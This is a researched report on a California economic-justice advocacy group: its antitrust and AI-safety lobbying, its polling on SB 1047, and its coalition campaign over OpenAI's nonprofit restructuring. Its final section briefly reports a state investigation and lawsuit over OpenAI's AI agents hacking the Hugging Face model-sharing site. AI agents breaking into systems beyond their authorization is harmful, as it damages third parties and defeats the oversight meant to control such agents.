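The cuts split the sponsors. The American Economic Liberties Project, which had worked on the bill for nearly four years, changed its position to "oppose unless amended". It said that private plaintiffs have brought about 90 percent of federal antitrust cases and that prosecutors can't recover damages for businesses harmed by a monopoly. It also objected to a late amendment that excluded single-firm claims from the state's Unfair Competition Law. If courts read that amendment broadly, some businesses could lose claims they have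 today.

ESCAA continued to support the bill. In Economic Security California Action's *California Senate Votes to End a Century of Monopoly Impunity* (2026), Olle urged the Assembly to accept the amendments and Newsom to sign the bill. Olle said the Chamber had bet that removing "one enforcement mechanism" would kill the bill, and had lost.

The Chamber's behavior suggests otherwise. After the changes, it took AB 1776 off its list of bills that it says drive up costs, according to CalMatters (2026). Economic Security California Action had also promised more at the start. In the full headline of its launch announcement, *New Bill Would Update Century-Old Antitrust Statute* (2026), it said the bill would give workers, consumers and small businesses "New Power to Fight Back", but none of them can sue under the final version.

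### What Newsom signed

Newsom signed the COMPETE Act on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) called it a "hollow victory" for some of its biggest proponents, but the act still gives state prosecutors a new power. It also covers monopsony, in which one dominant buyer holds down what it pays, so an employer that dominates a local job market could face a case over wages even without an agreement with other employers.

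As Morrison Foerster explains, a prosecutor must show that the company has substantial market power and that its conduct had an anticompetitive purpose or effect. The company can then argue that the conduct benefits competition. If it succeeds, the prosecutor must prove that the company could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. California-based businesses with no more than 100 employees and $10 million in average annual revenue are exempt.

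Without private lawsuits, enforcement depends largely on prosecutors' budgets. The 2026 state budget includes about $14.3 million for antitrust enforcement, according to Paul Weiss' *Proposed Expansion of California’s Cartwright Act Passes Senate* (2026). The state's Department of Finance opposed the bill, partly because the number and cost of the cases the attorney general would bring were unknown.

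### Self-preferencing and surveillance pricing

ESCAA sponsored SB 1074, the BASED Act, with Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley startup investor. According to *California's BASED Act Defeated* (Tsai, 2026), Wiener's bill would have applied to platforms worth more than $1 trillion with at least 100 million monthly users in the United States. It would have banned self-preferencing, in which a platform favors its own products over those of businesses that depend on it. The bill would have prohibited platforms from burying competitors in search results, using sellers' private data to copy their products, or barring sellers from charging less elsewhere.

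The Senate's privacy committee deadlocked 3 to 3 on April 20, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026). ESCAA blamed the technology companies in *Big Tech Influence Prevails Over Innovators, Advocates on Self-Preferencing* (2026). But Gibson Dunn's *Latest California Antitrust Proposal Fails While Others Remain Under Consideration* (2026) reports that the Law Revision Commission, whose authority ESCAA relied on for the COMPETE Act, had also declined to endorse a sweeping ban on self-preferencing. Gibson Dunn is a law firm that testified at the hearing.

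The committee could have voted on SB 1074 again, but the bill was still in committee in late June and died when the two-year session ended on August 31. The COMPETE Act may cover some of the same conduct, and Morrison Foerster expects prosecutors to take an interest in self-preferencing.

AB 2564, Assemblymember Chris Ward's bill on surveillance pricing, came much closer to passing. The April version banned retailers from basing prices on personally identifying information, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2564 (Ward)* (2026). It allowed price differences that reflected the cost of serving different customers, and discounts for everyone who met published criteria. Opponents said the ban would restrict personalized discounts, while supporters said stores could keep offering discounts if they explained who qualified, according to KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill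 to ban surveillance pricing* (2026). Economic Security California wanted stronger remedies than the bill provided, since customers could sue to stop the practice but could not get their money back.

The Assembly first passed AB 2564 by 42 to 21, one vote more than it needed. The Senate passed an amended version by 22 to 14 on August 31, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026). The Assembly had until midnight to approve the amendments but missed the deadline, so the bill never reached Newsom, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*. Grocers had made defeating the bill their highest priority of the year, and the California Grocers Association celebrated in *Grocery Industry Notches Win on Surveillance Pricing* (2026).

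### Mergers, data centers and algorithms at work

Economic Security California also wants a state law that would let California block any merger that poses an "appreciable risk" to competition. The attorney general now has to challenge mergers in federal court under federal law. In highly concentrated markets, the companies would have to prove that their merger was harmless. The law would also cover companies that buy up many small rivals one at a time, in deals too small to require notice to federal regulators.

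On electricity, the group wants data centers to pay in advance for their full grid connection, sign contracts with minimum charges and lose their tax breaks. Its main local example is Santa Clara, where data centers use 60 percent of the power and yearly rate increases have grown from 2 or 3 percent to as much as 10 percent. The city utility's rates are still about 40 percent lower than those of PG&E, the state's largest electric utility, according to the Economic Security Project memo. The memo also states that utility bills near data centers rose 267 percent in five years, but later gives that figure as a maximum.

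A 2025 law, SB 57, requires the state's utilities commission to study whether households are subsidizing data centers. The group wants the legislature to ban any subsidy the study finds, but it is asking for the advance payments without waiting for the study's results.

For workers, the agenda calls for a ban on facial recognition, software that scores people on their predicted behavior, and algorithmic wage discrimination. It would bar employers from disciplining or firing anyone based solely on an automated system, and require them to give notice before introducing AI tools or making AI-driven mass layoffs. Workers could appeal high-risk automated decisions to a human. The agenda names no pending bill for these proposals or for those on data centers.

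## How does it organize and lobby?

The group's most visible work in Sacramento is at committee hearings. It testified on AB 1018, a bill related to automated decisions at work, a year before its own agenda called for limits on such decisions. It also employs a lobbyist, commissions polls and brings other groups together. Since January 2025, its charitable side has taken part in a campaign to get the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring.

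### Testimony in committee

CalMatters' Digital Democracy database lists testimony from the group at two hearings on SB 53. The recorded discussion lasted seven minutes at the first, on March 25, 2025, and 24 minutes at the second, on September 11. By the second hearing, late cuts had left what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "very light-touch approach". The full Assembly voted the day after that hearing, so testimony there could hardly have changed the text.

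The group also testified on bills about restrictive employment contracts, limits on what can replace a closed grocery store, and penalties for unpaid wages. The wage bill, SB 310, would have let workers sue for the penalties. CalChamber's *2025 major victories* (2026) takes credit for stopping that provision a year before the same business lobby opposed allowing private lawsuits under the COMPETE Act.

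CalMatters' staff decide which similarly named organizations to combine in the database. They have merged the group with the Family Economic Security Partnership, which Economic Security Project does not list as a related organization in its tax return. Some of the 30 bill positions in the entry, such as support for a Medi-Cal data dashboard, may therefore belong to another organization. The data also do not cover 2019 to 2022, so they leave out the campaign to expand the CalEITC.

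### Lobbyists and money

Organizations that employ lobbyists in California must file regular reports, which the state publishes in its Cal-Access database. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) enforces the rules. Its *Lobbying Rules* defines a lobbyist as someone paid to communicate directly with state officials to influence legislative or administrative action. Under FPPC advice from 2026, an employer must also report what it pays other staff to influence legislation. ESCAA's reported lobbying total should therefore include some campaign staff time as well as the pay of its legislative advocate, Loyal Terry.

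It is unclear how much the group spent on state lobbying for SB 1047 or SB 53. ESP Action spent just under $100,000 lobbying on the CalEITC in 2019, which gives a sense of scale but predates the AI work. The California Chamber of Commerce spent $3.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than ESP Action's total nationwide spending in 2024.

Technology investors also hired lobbyists to oppose SB 1047. The American Prospect reported in August 2024 that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist with personal ties to Governor Newsom, to seek a veto. Y Combinator had hired its first lobbyist in the state, also someone close to the governor. By 2026 Y Combinator was ESCAA's partner on SB 1074, a competition bill, even though it had opposed the group on AI safety.

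### What the YouGov poll measured

Eleven days before the veto, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill. YouGov surveyed 1,136 registered voters online from September 11 to 13, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. About one in eight Americans lives in California, so a representative sample would have included only around 140 of Newsom's constituents.

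The full results are in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). Respondents read that the bill would make developers of the most powerful AI systems test them before release. If a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". Respondents saw no argument against the bill. Based on this description, 78 percent supported it, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were not sure.

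The 80 percent figure comes from the next question, which asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill and offered no "not sure" option. Without that option, support was two points higher than in the first question and opposition was eight points higher.

YouGov then told respondents that the bill would also create a publicly owned cloud computing center (CalCompute). Support for signing fell to 72 percent overall, and from 71 to 59 percent among Republicans. Economic Security Project Action's two-page summary leaves out this question.

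A month earlier, the Chamber had promoted a poll with the opposite result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 46 percent of likely California voters opposed SB 1047 and 28 percent supported it. Respondents had just read that the law would require "small startup companies" to risk tens of millions of dollars in fines, although it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. An earlier question told them that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, equal to more than half of the state's workforce.

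Olle told The American Prospect that the Chamber's poll was "questionable at best and devious at worst". ESP Action's own poll described the bill more accurately, but it also presented only one side.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, ran better polls. Its first statewide poll on the bill, *SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024), included arguments from both sides. In September 2024, AIPI wrote another poll with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of likely voters supported the bill.

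| Poll in 2024 | Respondents | Arguments shown | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's own poll, July | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, August | 1,005 likely California voters | Against | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov for ESP Action, September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | None against | 78% | 12% |
| Institute's poll with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

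The two balanced polls suggest that around 60 percent of Californians supported the bill after reading a short description of it. Support fell when respondents read more detail. In the September poll with Ball, 54 percent sided with supporters after reading fuller arguments. When respondents read which public figures and organizations were on each side, 48 percent sided with supporters and 33 percent with opponents.

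### Standing networks

Economic Security Project Action says it helped develop the California Antimonopoly Table. Organizers use "table" to mean a standing alliance whose members coordinate their work. The group describes this one as a network of organizations from different sectors seeking an economy that works for communities of color, small businesses and working people.

It does not name the table's members or credit the table with any particular campaign. Such a table might produce an alliance like the 11 co-sponsors of the COMPETE Act, but it is unclear whether those co-sponsors are members.

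The guaranteed income networks are larger and more practical. The group leads two "communities of practice", one for California and one national, with more than a thousand advocates, researchers and people who run cash programs. It also works with Los Angeles County on a pilot, Claim Your Cash. Some families who qualify for tax credits never file a tax return, so county officials contact eligible low-income families and refer them to community organizations that prepare returns for free.

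### The OpenAI petition

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, in which early investors could earn up to 100 times their money. In December 2024, it announced that the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a public mission. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company but would no longer run it.

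On January 29, 2025, 27 organizations asked Bonta to stop the plan. Natalie Foster signed for the Economic Security Project, but the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, an advocacy nonprofit, led the coalition, which became known as EyesOnOpenAI. The consumer group Public Citizen had written to Bonta about OpenAI's nonprofit status a year earlier.

San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) sets out the legal argument. A charity must use its assets only for its charitable purpose. Because OpenAI had built its technology as a charity, the coalition said the public had a claim on the technology's value. It argued that a company that also had to consider its shareholders could not take over those assets without compensating the public. California's attorney general could step in because the office supervises charities that operate in the state,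 even those incorporated elsewhere.

The coalition cited the precedent of health insurers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed care business to a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. Under pressure from the attorney general and the state's health plan regulator, Blue Cross later funded two independent foundations with more than $3 billion in stock and cash. A similar deal with Health Net created the California Wellness Foundation. That foundation and the California Endowment, one of the two that Blue Cross funded, signed the letter.

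The coalition followed with a formal petition on April 9, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported that the coalition had about 60 members. The petitioners asked Bonta to halt the restructuring until he had calculated the market value of the nonprofit's assets and ordered OpenAI to transfer that amount to independent charities.

Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025) put the assets at "up to $300 billion", about what investors thought the whole company was worth, including their own stake. Later that month, former OpenAI employees sent Bonta a separate letter stressing the threat to the nonprofit's mission. The coalition, as Fortune noted, focused instead on fair payment.

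### Why the charity did the talking

Olle spoke in this campaign as director of Economic Security California, the charity, but had appeared as director of ESCAA in the announcement of the SB 1047 poll. Tax law explains the difference. A charity's lobbying limit applies to attempts to influence legislation, and the coalition was asking Bonta to enforce an existing law. The limit therefore didn't restrict the charity's campaigning, which it could fund with tax-deductible gifts. Private foundations, which face tighter lobbying limits, could sign for the same reason.

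The division of labor therefore exists mostly on paper, since the same staff press regulators for the charity and lobby legislators for ESCAA. Outsiders often miss the legal distinction. The American Prospect, for instance, called Economic Security California a co-sponsor of SB 1047.

### OpenAI's reply and the October 2025 deal

OpenAI changed its plan on May 5, 2025, less than four weeks after the petition, so that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers said in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the coalition was asking Bonta to stop a conversion that nobody was planning. That was true by then, but the coalition had written its petition in response to the December plan.

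The lawyers also rejected the comparison with health insurers. They said nothing was being sold because the nonprofit would stay in charge. They also said the insurance cases had relied on a statute that covered only health facilities. But by the coalition's account, the legislature passed that statute in 1996 in response to the conversions, so the earliest conversions could not have relied on it. OpenAI's stronger point was that the nonprofit had received shares in 2019 that an independent valuation found to be worth a fair price, and that it still held them.

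Bonta settled the matter with an agreement on October 27, 2025, and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced the next day that Delaware would not object either. The terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
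- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions.
- Bonta gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of California.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must have no seat on the company's board.

The foundation received about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The coalition had wanted the money to go to charities independent of OpenAI instead. It also objected that most directors could still sit on both boards. The agreement addresses this conflict with annual training in the directors' duties to each board, partly provided by the company's own compliance chief. The agreement contains no valuation, and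 Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit.

The coalition has since described itself as "one of the driving forces" behind Bonta's investigation, but the dates do not support this. The investigation was already under way when the coalition sent its first letter, which thanked Bonta for it. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the investigation had lasted a year and a half, which puts its start around April 2024. The coalition may have helped persuade OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, but OpenAI was also talking to two attorneys general and fighting a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk.

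### Calls to reopen the deal

Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026, and the coalition cited the evidence when it urged Bonta to revisit the agreement. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition asked for an independent valuation before OpenAI sold shares to the public and a review of whether the foundation's board was independent enough. Aguilar, the head of LatinoProsperity, said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta.

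That accusation matters legally because Bonta promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. Neither side can end the agreement alone, so proof that OpenAI had withheld such facts would probably be the best way to reopen it.

The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit because he had waited too long to file it. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition wrote to Bonta again the following week. OpenAI had agreed to buy computing equipment from Cerebras, a chip company that listed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two other OpenAI leaders among its investors. The coalition called this self-dealing and asked Bonta to obtain the documents.

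It then turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock offerings. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) urged the commission to pause OpenAI's planned share sale or attach conditions until the company disclosed its governance risks. Aguilar and Bracy also reported that Bonta's office had confirmed an "ongoing investigation" of OpenAI but did not say what it covered.

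When Bonta did act, in August, he announced an investigation into how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta also calls the company a public nuisance.

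Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes a complaint about security failures and obstructed investigations, with no mention of charitable assets. Bonta does not appear to have reopened the 2025 agreement. But the defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee oversees how the company develops its models, so the case could still test whether that oversight, which the coalition called too weak, was working.
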